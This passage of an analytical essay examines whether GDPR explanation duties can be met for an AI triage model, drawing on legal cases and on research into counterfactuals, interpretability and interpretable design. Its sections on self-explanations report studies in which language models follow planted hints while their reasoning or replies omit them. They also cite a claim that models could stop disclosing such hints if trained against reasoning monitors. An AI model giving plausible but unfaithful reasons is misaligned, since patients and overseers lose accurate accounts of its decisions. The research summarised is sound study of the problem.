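The limit on queries protects the developer's secrets and other people's privacy, since someone could infer sensitive information from enough answers. But a few queries reveal more about a decision based on a form with 20 fields than one based on free text, which can be edited in countless ways. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows everything about their own life but not which part of it is relevant.

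They therefore suggest that case workers help people choose their queries, and that organisations publish summaries of the factors their models rely on most. This would help, but it removes much of the original appeal of counterfactuals, which was that they are cheap and need no expert. The GDPR doesn't expressly oblige a hospital to accept such queries. A hospital that already has a patient complaints office could probably handle them at moderate cost, because staff there could learn from one case which queries to try in the next.

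### Whether the reason was a good one

Even a well-chosen query shows only what affected the score. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that people also need a justification, and that technical explanations alone are a "regulatory fiction". In credit scoring, for example, he argues that a rejected applicant should receive the facts of the case, the legal and contractual rules that apply, and an argument that connects them to the result.

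Górski compares the bank to a court. A judge has to give reasons that the law recognises, but isn't expected to describe the brain activity behind the decision. Nor can a judge simply write that an expert witness has decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit score either. He adds that lawyers in earlier studies struggled to make sense of texts in which software had highlighted the important passages, because they are used to working with facts, evidence and arguments.

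A purely technical answer is incomplete because rerunning the model can't show whether anxiety should count against someone with chest pain.

However, a justification can be reasonable and still have nothing to do with how the decision was made. For example, a letter might cite the patient's normal blood pressure when it didn't affect the score. That letter would fail the Court of Justice's test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, even if the hospital's rules allow patients with normal readings to wait. Górski doesn't discuss that judgment, and the court decisions he cites to support a less detailed standard came before it.

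The comparison with judges also has limits. Judges sometimes give respectable reasons for decisions reached out of prejudice, a weakness of human judgement that lawmakers have no reason to copy. A judge's stated reasons also constrain later cases, because lawyers can cite them and a higher court can reject them. A letter about blood pressure doesn't change how the triage model will treat the next note with the same two phrases.

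Górski's conclusion is more moderate than his title, since he wants the right to cover a legal justification in addition to a technical explanation. Prajescu and Confalonieri describe a way of representing legal precedents that shows how the two could fit together. It uses one rule for each side and a third that settles which of them prevails. A hospital's triage rules could have the same form:

1. Chest pain makes a case urgent.
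2. A history of anxiety makes it less urgent.
3. If both apply, chest pain prevails.

The counterfactual shows that anxiety in effect prevailed in the model's decision, and the third rule shows that this was wrong. The patient needs the counterfactual to know that the hospital broke its rule, and needs the rule because the hospital could otherwise reply that the model had simply found a useful pattern.

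### Whether machines face a stricter standard

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gave an influential moral defence of the right to explanation in 2022. As Huang and Grote summarise it, she bases the right on people's interest in informed self-advocacy. People need to understand the rules of the institutions that make decisions about them, both to pursue their own goals and to object when a decision is wrong. The argument doesn't depend on the GDPR, so it would apply even where the law grants no such right.

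Critics, including John Zerilli and colleagues in 2019, object that the right to explanation holds machines to a higher standard than people. More recent critics argue that it demands more transparency than service industries, public policy or even good scientific practice normally provide. The law does treat the two differently. If a nurse decides without an automated system that a patient must wait, Article 15(1)(h) gives the patient no right to learn the nurse's logic. The nurse may not know it either, and may sincerely give a reason that played no part in the decision.

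Some differences between nurses and models justify different rules. A patient can ask a nurse why they have to wait, mention the pain in their arm and get a new decision within a minute. A model's bias affects everyone whose note contains the same phrases, not just one nurse's patients. A model is also much easier to test, because the hospital can rerun it in seconds with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a nurse.

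Other critics would replace individual explanations with measures such as studies of a model's effects on society or approval by an independent body, as with medicines. Huang and Grote object that this gives the affected person no active part. Approval could show that a triage model is right for 95% of patients, but it wouldn't help anyone find out whether they belong to the other 5%. Individual explanations and approval both seem worth having, and approval would do more for patients who never ask for an explanation.

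The objection is strongest against demands for a full account of a model's internal workings, since nobody could give one for a nurse. But a patient could reasonably ask a nurse which phrase made the difference and why the hospital thinks it should count, so the objection is weak against asking the same about a model. Demands for case workers and answers to individual queries fall somewhere in between. Huang and Grote don't settle how much cost is tolerable, and a hospital could fairly point out that it doesn't assign a case worker to everyone who disagrees with a nurse.

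## Explanations that a language model writes about itself

If the hospital builds its triage tool from a generative model, it can simply ask the model why the patient has to wait. The model might reply:

> The patient can wait because their vital signs are stable.

This reply is short, concerns this patient and needs no technical knowledge to understand. But suppose the note records a normal pulse and blood pressure as well as the two phrases, and that the patient would have been sent straight to a doctor if "history of anxiety" had been deleted. In that case, the reply doesn't mention the anxiety even though it changed the decision.

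### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

A language model writes its chain of thought before its answer, so the steps can influence the answer. Developers train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, to write long chains of thought, often in a separate text that users may not see.

A justification comes after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer. If the hospital asks for reasons a week later in a new session, the model receives only the note and the earlier answer. It has no record of the calculation that produced that answer, and it writes reasons that fit both the note and the answer. Those reasons may happen to be correct.

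Ordinary training doesn't guarantee that either kind of text is faithful. A model first learns to predict the next token in existing text. Staff often mention stable vital signs when they write about patients who can wait, so the model is likely to write those words whatever led to its verdict. Later in training, people or other models rate the replies. They can judge whether an explanation sounds reasonable, but they can't compare it with the model's internal calculation. Developers of reasoning models also reward correct final answers. This favours chains of thought that lead to such answers, but the reward is the same whether or not the text mentions everything that affected the result.

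### The first experiments

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether a model's chain of thought would mention biases they had added to its prompts. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. In other prompts, someone suggested a wrong answer. These biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the models often chose the favoured position and wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers, but never mentioned the pattern in their explanations.

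Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning instead of the question. A 175-billion-parameter model wrote 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks. The researchers cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what was left. The chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. They also inserted mistakes, such as changing 24% to 20% in a calculation, and let the model continue from there. Both tests ranked the tasks in almost the same order by how much the answer depended on the reasoning.

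In tests by Lanham and colleagues, a model got 43% of algebra questions right with a chain of thought and 28% without, but it got 96% of the easiest science questions right either way. If a model would have given the same answer without the reasoning, there is little ground for treating the reasoning as the cause. Lanham and colleagues add that whether the reasoning affects the answer doesn't by itself show whether it is faithful. They also found that larger models wrote less faithful reasoning on most tasks.

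### Hints and reasoning models

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied Turpin's idea to reasoning models in 2025. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as a user's suggested answer or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The chains that left out the hint were longer, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete.

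*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the types of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for those that made a wrong answer look like the model's own earlier answer. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. A different classifier would change the percentages, but by much less than the gap between the best and worst models.

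A companion paper compares the reasoning with the reply that the user sees. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint and searched both texts for words related to it:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Reasoning and reply | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Reply only | 0.5% |

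For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, none of the 819 replies contained such a word, although 93% of the reasoning texts did. Keyword searches miss paraphrases, and a word such as "source" can appear without any link to the hint. But the gap is too large to dismiss. A hospital that copies only the visible reply into its letter may therefore leave out an influence that its own records show.

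Medical questions produce similar results. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models, on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When the correct answer was in the same position in every example, the models wrongly chose that position in at most 2% of cases. But when they were told that a wrong option was correct, they followed this hint 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while those of the other two models almost never did.

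Afolabi and colleagues also removed the reasoning steps one at a time, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. This is weaker evidence than the hint result because several steps may contain the same information. Erasure tests have the same problem. The hint result is also more worrying for triage. A note is unlikely to include the words "the correct answer is B", but it might include "family doctor suspects panic attack". A model could follow that remark and then mention only the vital signs in its explanation.

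A newer model may be less open than an older one. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought.

### Tasks that need written reasoning

A model can copy a simple hint without writing anything down. *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) compares simple hints with hints that take some work to use, following an earlier study of Google's Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues. Dhoot tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 60 science questions that each model could already answer. The simple hint gave the letter of a wrong answer directly, while the complex hint made the model calculate it by turning letters into numbers, adding them and taking the remainder after dividing by four.

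With simple hints, every model chose the hinted wrong answer and left the hint unmentioned more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, the difference was at most 5 points, and models that used the hint generally wrote out the calculation. Dhoot points out that the models may have been unable to work out some complex hints, or less likely to follow them, so the result doesn't show that a hard task makes a model more honest.

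Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, approached the question from the other side. They took correct chains of thought, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In 21,238 continuations by Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, the share that carried the error through to a wrong answer rose with the difficulty of the task:

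| Task | Accuracy without the error | Error carried through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The kind of error also differed between the mathematics and the other two tasks, but further tests with matched errors showed that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. The pattern was similar in a small Llama model and weaker in a small model trained for reasoning, which carried fewer errors through. None of the three models has more than 9 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the largest models.

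Together with Lanham's algebra result, these experiments suggest that a chain of thought is most informative when the model couldn't have reached the answer without it. A large model can probably classify a triage note of a few lines at once, so its written reasoning may have little to do with its decision. The reasoning would more likely be informative for a long file with conflicting test results. Neither study used clinical notes, so applying their results to triage is an inference.

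### How well self-explanations predict a model's behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests with planted hints look only for failures and overlook how useful explanations can be. In their own test, a model reads a short profile, for example of someone who may have heart disease, and gives a verdict with an explanation. A second model then predicts the first model's verdict on a similar person whose profile differs in one or two details. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

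$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 84%, for example, it gains 4 of a possible 20 points and scores 0.20. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of profiles, average scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations by other models that had reached the same verdict helped less, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

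However, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictor models got the answer wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 explained its choice in a moral dilemma by a principle of not intervening, but chose to intervene when the researchers swapped the sexes of the people at risk. A good average is enough for a developer who wants to understand a model's general behaviour, but it doesn't protect a patient whose letter contains one of the misleading explanations.

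*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested three older models on yes-or-no questions and found that explanations helped judges predict a model's behavior about equally well whether the model wrote them before or after its answer. Chains of thought improved a weaker judge's predictions by 30.2 percentage points on average, and justifications written afterwards improved them by 31.5. For a stronger judge, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points. A hospital therefore can't assume that a chain of thought is the better explanation just because the model wrote it before the answer.

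Training a model to report accurately on its own decisions may make its explanations more faithful. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o chose between products on behalf of characters, such as which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, and reported how heavily it had weighted each attribute. These reports had a correlation of 0.46 with the weights that the researchers estimated from its choices. After the model was trained to report accurately on choices for other characters, the correlation rose to 0.71. Choosing cereals is very different from triage, but the result shows that unfaithful reports are partly due to how developers currently train models.

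*From Plausible to Actionable* points out that self-explanations can also change between runs of the same model on the same input. A hospital that didn't like the first reason could ask again until it got a more convenient one. Hospitals should at least settle the wording of the question in advance and keep every reply.

### Differences between groups of people

A model might also write better explanations for some people than for others. Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, wrote 80 scenarios about hiring, medical triage, credit and legal judgments. Each scenario had two versions that differed only in a detail, such as a name, that suggested the person's sex, race, age or religion. Five models each explained the decisions already stated in the prompts, which produced 400 pairs of explanations.

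The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 30 words on average, but the gap was 13.5 words or less in half of the pairs. The average gap was 74 words for Qwen3 32B and under 13 for Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen3's gap reached 115 words in the medical scenarios. Qwen3 sometimes wrote fewer than ten words about one person and several paragraphs about the other.

Veldanda found statistically significant disparities on all eight measures, which also included tone, hedging and reading level. But this test makes it too easy to find a disparity, because it counts any change in wording as one, regardless of which group got the longer text, and Veldanda did not compare two names from the same group.

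The results that take direction into account are more useful but modest. Explanations for women were on average 17 words longer than those for men. Explanations for Muslims contained fewer distinct reasons than those for Christians, but that difference is based on only eight scenarios. Race and age made no significant difference. Only 4 of 25 such comparisons were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

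Telling the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations, did not significantly reduce the differences in length. The study doesn't measure faithfulness, since the models were explaining decisions they hadn't made. A hospital still has reason to compare its letters across groups, because a patient who receives one vague sentence has less to dispute than one who receives three specific reasons. A standard letter with fixed fields would remove much of the variation.

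### Whether "vital signs stable" satisfies the GDPR

A hospital could reasonably argue that sending the patient the model's sentence satisfies Article 15(1)(h). The sentence is concise and intelligible, refers to the patient's own data and explains the verdict. If it comes from the chain of thought, the model used it as input when producing the verdict, so it was part of the procedure. The Court of Justice also lets controllers simplify their explanations.

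Some researchers would support part of this argument. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, treats a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a complete account of the model's reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) attributes part of the apparent unfaithfulness to incompleteness. On this view, leaving out the anxiety doesn't make a text false, just as an omission doesn't make a doctor's brief note false.

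The patient's answer would be that *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires the procedure and principles "actually applied", and that the hospital can check this. Suppose it runs each version of the note 100 times, with fresh reasoning each time, and gets these made-up results:

| Version of the note | Runs in which the patient waits |
| --- | --- |
| Full note | 65 |
| Without pulse and blood pressure | 64 |
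| Without "history of anxiety" | 20 |

The vital signs hardly affect the decision here, so the sentence gives a false reason and can't be defended as merely incomplete. The results also show that the same patient would have seen a doctor at once in 35 of 100 runs. The hospital should probably disclose that too, since chance was part of the procedure.

Sometimes both sides will be partly right. "History of anxiety" may have made the model more likely to write "vital signs stable", and that sentence may then have made "wait" more likely. If technicians replaced the sentence with "chest pain needs urgent assessment" and the verdict changed, they would know that the reasoning affected the result, but not why the model had written the original sentence. Jia and Mu likewise limit their claims to the text's effect on the answer.

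The patient has the better argument whenever the omitted phrase decided the outcome. But if the tests show that the vital signs did affect the verdict, the sentence could stay in the letter, next to a statement about the anxiety.

An erasure test like the one in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a paper on clinical decision support, would expose the false reason. It would reveal the anxiety's influence only if someone also tested phrases that the explanation doesn't mention. After these tests, the hospital would have most of what it needs for a counterfactual explanation, and the model's own sentence would add little beyond readable wording.

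### Whether the patient can ask for the stored reasoning

If the hospital keeps the chain of thought, the patient may ask to read it. Article 15 of the GDPR gives people access to their personal data, defined as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. No court seems to have ruled on a request like this, but older judgments of the Court of Justice offer some guidance.

In *YS and Others* (2014), which concerned applications for residence permits, the Court held that the applicants' data in an official's internal memo were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court interpreted personal data more broadly, to include opinions and assessments as well as facts, and so held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper are the candidate's personal data.

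A passage such as "known anxiety, probably a panic attack" is an assessment of the patient, so *Nowak* seems the closer precedent. A passage that only interprets the hospital's triage rules looks more like the legal analysis in *YS and Others*. The two may be hard to separate when one sentence contains both. In *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), the Court held that people can obtain extracts or even whole documents where they need them to exercise their rights effectively. The patient would therefore have a good argument for seeing most of the text, unless the hospital could show that disclosure would harm trade secrets or other people's rights.

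But the hospital may not have the chain of thought. Some developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning, and the hospital may have stored only the verdict. Recital 64 of the GDPR states that a controller shouldn't keep personal data just to answer possible requests. That could excuse a missing chain of thought, but it wouldn't excuse the hospital from explaining the decision another way.

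Giving the person the model's chain of thought wouldn't meet the duty to explain either. It is often thousands of tokens long, which is too long to be concise, and it can leave out what decided the case. It is more useful as evidence. For example, a patient who received the letter about vital signs could find "known anxiety, probably a panic attack" in the stored text and demand a review.

Regular disclosure might give developers a motive to train models to make their reasoning look respectable, because they would expect patients and their lawyers to read it. Dhoot says that models now tend to write down the hints they use, but warns that they could stop if developers trained them against the systems that monitor their reasoning.

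## Reading a model's internal computation, and models built to be readable

If a hospital has a model's files, technicians can examine the calculation that produced a patient's score instead of relying on the model's own explanation of why the patient waited. The hospital could also choose a system whose decision rule people can read.

### From neurons to features

Between its attention steps, a Transformer passes each token's vector through layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the token's vector. If one neuron responded only to anxiety, technicians could check whether it was active when the model processed the patient's note. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, known as superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has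 neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them.

Researchers have therefore tried to recover the concepts with a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rewrite the model's activations x as a mixture of a few items, called features, from a very long list:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a$$

Here a holds the activation of every feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

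$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises using many features at once, so almost all of them stay at zero for any given token. Researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the passages in which it is most active, so a label such as "panic attack" is their interpretation.

### How Anthropic traced single answers

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, turned features into a method for following one answer through a model. It has six steps:

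1. Train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces what the layers of neurons output, so that its features can stand in for the neurons.
2. Run the prompt and fix the attention weights at their values from that run. Wherever the features fail to reproduce the original calculation, add an "error node" that makes up the difference.
3. Calculate the direct effect of each active feature on each later one.
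4. Delete the features and connections that hardly affect the answer. This typically removes nine in ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. Group similar features by hand and draw the result, which is called an attribution graph.
6. Suppress or strengthen groups of features in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

The effect in the third step is a simple product:

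$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "panic attack" feature in the triage model has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.6 to the "urgent" feature. Its effect on that feature is the product of the two, −1.2. The input to the "urgent" feature is the sum of the effects from all sources, so technicians can see how much each source contributed.

The sixth step matters most, because the graph describes the stand-in, not the model. Ameisen and colleagues ran a small 18-layer model with features in place of its neurons and no error nodes. It produced the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts, which excluded those on which the original was most confident. Error nodes correct the differences for a single prompt, but nobody can interpret them.

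### The diagnosis example

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. It asked which one other symptom to check for. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

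The graph contained a group of features for preeclampsia, although the term does not appear in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most to that group, followed by blood pressure and then the other symptoms. The preeclampsia features activated features for further symptoms, including the two in the answers. A weaker group represented disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts.

The researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features in the original model. This also switched off the features for preeclampsia's symptoms, and the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. This is good evidence that the answer depended on an intermediate diagnosis. No attribution score for the words in the prompt could have shown this, because the prompt doesn't name the diagnosis.

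The analysis was less successful on another prompt, closer to the triage case, about a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model proposed asking about chest pain. Features for a heart attack and related conditions supported this answer, but the symptoms in the prompt had only weak effects on those features. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared two diagnoses or whether the danger of a heart attack had influenced it.

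They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". Even in these successful cases, the method explains only a small fraction of what the model computed, and the published examples are a selection of them. The method also doesn't explain why attention moved information from one token to another. In the triage note, attention may link "anxiety" to "chest pain", so a graph could miss why the two terms together made the patient wait.

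*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders, attribution methods and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a study in which a brain scanner and the standard statistics of the time appeared to detect social emotions in a dead salmon. An expert who traces a triage decision through a model should therefore repeat the analysis on an untrained copy. The original explanation is weak evidence if the analysis of the copy produces an equally convincing one.

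### Whether neurons were readable all along

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata disputes the assumption behind much of this effort that single neurons are too confusing to study. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these activations have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model.

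Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. That is a problem because, as *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) explains, researchers use several criteria to decide whether a neuron has a single meaning, and the same neuron can meet one and fail another.

More formal studies, however, support the same conclusion. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, though the mixture looks random if one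 considers only what activates the neuron.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given one of these descriptions, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

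These findings would remove the need to train a transcoder, which takes considerable money and effort and produces only a stand-in for part of the model. Neurons are part of the model that made the decision. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a tracing method that uses neurons directly, and found that a computation can be described about as compactly with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. The question isn't settled, because Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had found neurons clearly worse than features.

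Readable neurons also don't guarantee a short explanation. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its error may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons per token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the largest model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. If a hospital replaced its triage model with a larger one, a full account of the same decision would probably be longer.

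### Whether a trace could go in the hospital's letter

Suppose technicians trace the triage decision and find that "history of anxiety" activated a group of "panic attack" features, which lowered the score. They suppress the group, and the score rises from 0.35 to 0.78. The hospital could then write:

> Your note mentions a history of anxiety. The system treated this as a sign of a panic attack, which lowered your score below the level needed to see a doctor immediately.

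This letter is short and intelligible, and it describes a step the model actually took, so it fits the Court of Justice's test in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* well. It also gives the patient more to contest than just being told that the score would have been 0.80 without the phrase, because they can answer that nobody had examined them for a panic attack. They still wouldn't know why the model had learned the link, because a trace doesn't show where in the training data a pattern came from.

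The graph behind the letter would not be suitable to send because, even after the deletions, it often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Someone has to decide which of them to mention. Lindsey and colleagues describe their diagrams as "highly distilled and subjectively determined simplifications". A hospital facing a complaint could label the same group of features "low-risk presentation" and send a letter that was harder to challenge. The patient's expert could notice this only with access to the graph and the passages that activate the features.

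A trained researcher usually understands a graph within one to two hours, and checking it can take longer. An emergency desk could not do this for every patient, but the GDPR requires the explanation only when someone asks. If 20 patients a year asked, the tracing would take about 40 hours, plus the checks. The success rate is a bigger problem than the time. If a quarter of the traces worked, 15 of the 20 patients would still need another kind of explanation.

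Many hospitals couldn't trace a model's decision at all. Tracing, like computing gradients, requires the model's weights (its learned parameters), and a hospital that rents a model on the developer's servers doesn't have them. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes systems that are opaque only to the people they affect, because the institution could find out the reasons but doesn't share them, from systems that are opaque even to experts. A hospital with a rented model is in much the same position as its patient. The developer might be able to trace the decision, but the hospital can't, even though as controller it owes the patient the explanation.

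It could negotiate a contract under which the developer traces disputed decisions, or run an open model on its own computers. The studies of neurons by Goodfire and inneratom-ai used open models. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the results hold for models with unpublished designs.

The leading laboratories also probably won't supply hospitals with complete traces soon. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models fully to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

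Some of that work could still help a hospital check its system as a whole. In Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, single neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in retrained models. Technicians could search in the same way for neurons that respond to mental illness and lower the triage score.

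### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. An explanation that matched a model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong for some people, and they have no way of knowing that it is wrong for them.

Rudin also argued that readable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, at least when the data have meaningful named fields. One of her examples uses three short rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It does about as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use and whose formula is secret.

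Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism but considers the remedy out of date, because "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". That claim is too strong for triage, where a nurse could tick ten boxes on a form and a points table could score the answers. But the form would take up the nurse's time, and it would have no box for an anxiety disorder that began after a heart attack. Where an organisation needs software to read free text, Leonelli is right that some component has to be opaque, but designers can still limit what that component decides.

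### Selecting a passage and deciding from it alone

In a design that Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola published in 2016, one network selects words from a text and a second network predicts the result from those words only. Training minimises:

$$\bigl(\hat{y}(z\odot x)-y\bigr)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

Here z is 1 for each selected word and 0 for the others, so z⊙x is the text with only the selected words left. The prediction from those words is ŷ, and the correct result is y. The second term keeps the selection short. The third penalises gaps, so the network tends to select whole phrases.

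The first network might select "history of anxiety" from the triage note, and the second might then output "wait". The hospital could truthfully write that the second network never received the blood pressure reading. Erasure tests are also more reliable for this design than for an ordinary classifier, because the second network was trained on fragments.

The weakness is that the first network reads the whole input. It might learn to select "history of anxiety" when the pulse is normal and "chest pain" when it isn't. The second network would then only have to base its decision on which phrase was selected, so the decision would depend on the pulse even though the pulse wouldn't appear in the explanation.

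### Scoring named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced for images in 2020, splits a decision into two steps. A neural network first scores a fixed list of concepts that people have named, and a simple formula then turns those scores into the result. The formula receives no other information from the input.

A concept-based triage model could have this formula, with invented weights that reproduce the scores from the original example:

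| Line in the formula | Concept score for this note | Weight | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting value | | | −2.20 |
| Current chest pain | 1 | +3.58 | +3.58 |
| History of anxiety | 1 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Both together | 1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| Total | | | −0.62 |

A total of −0.62 gives a score of 0.35, so the patient still waits. But the joint effect now has its own line, whereas attribution methods divided it in different ways, and the weights are the same for every patient. If a court demanded the weights, as the Wiesbaden court did from SCHUFA, the hospital could provide the table that lists them.

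Doctors could also object to a line before anyone is harmed, and the hospital could delete it. An ordinary language model has no such lines to delete. If doctors decided that anxiety should not count for more when a patient has chest pain, deleting "Both together" would raise the total to 0.63 and the score to 0.65, and this patient and everyone like them would see a doctor at once.

Leonelli proposes a more elaborate version that replaces the points table with a Bayesian network. The network is a diagram of named variables, each with a table of probabilities that depend on the variables leading to it. For triage, one table would hold the four original scores, including 0.35 for a patient with chest pain and a history of anxiety, and domain experts would have to approve that number. A language model proposes values for the variables. If the values contradict one another, the network sends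 a specific question back to the language model. Leonelli admits that translating free text into these variables is an unsolved problem.

Designs like these also suit a hospital that rents its model. The hospital could ask the model a few fixed questions, such as whether the note reports current chest pain, and apply its own points table to the answers. It would control and understand the final step without access to the model's weights.

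### What readability costs

The evidence on accuracy depends on how much of the model has to be readable. Chung-En Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that their concept-based language models classified text about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. They tested the models on tasks such as sorting reviews and news, where a short list of concepts covers most of what matters. Triage notes contain rare combinations that nobody may have thought to name as concepts, so accuracy could fall more on them.

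Making the whole network readable has greater drawbacks. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, which left each neuron with only a few connections. Their circuits were much easier to follow, but the models became less capable as the researchers removed more connections. The trade-off was less severe in larger models, though the researchers couldn't yet keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and current commercial models have thousands of times as many.

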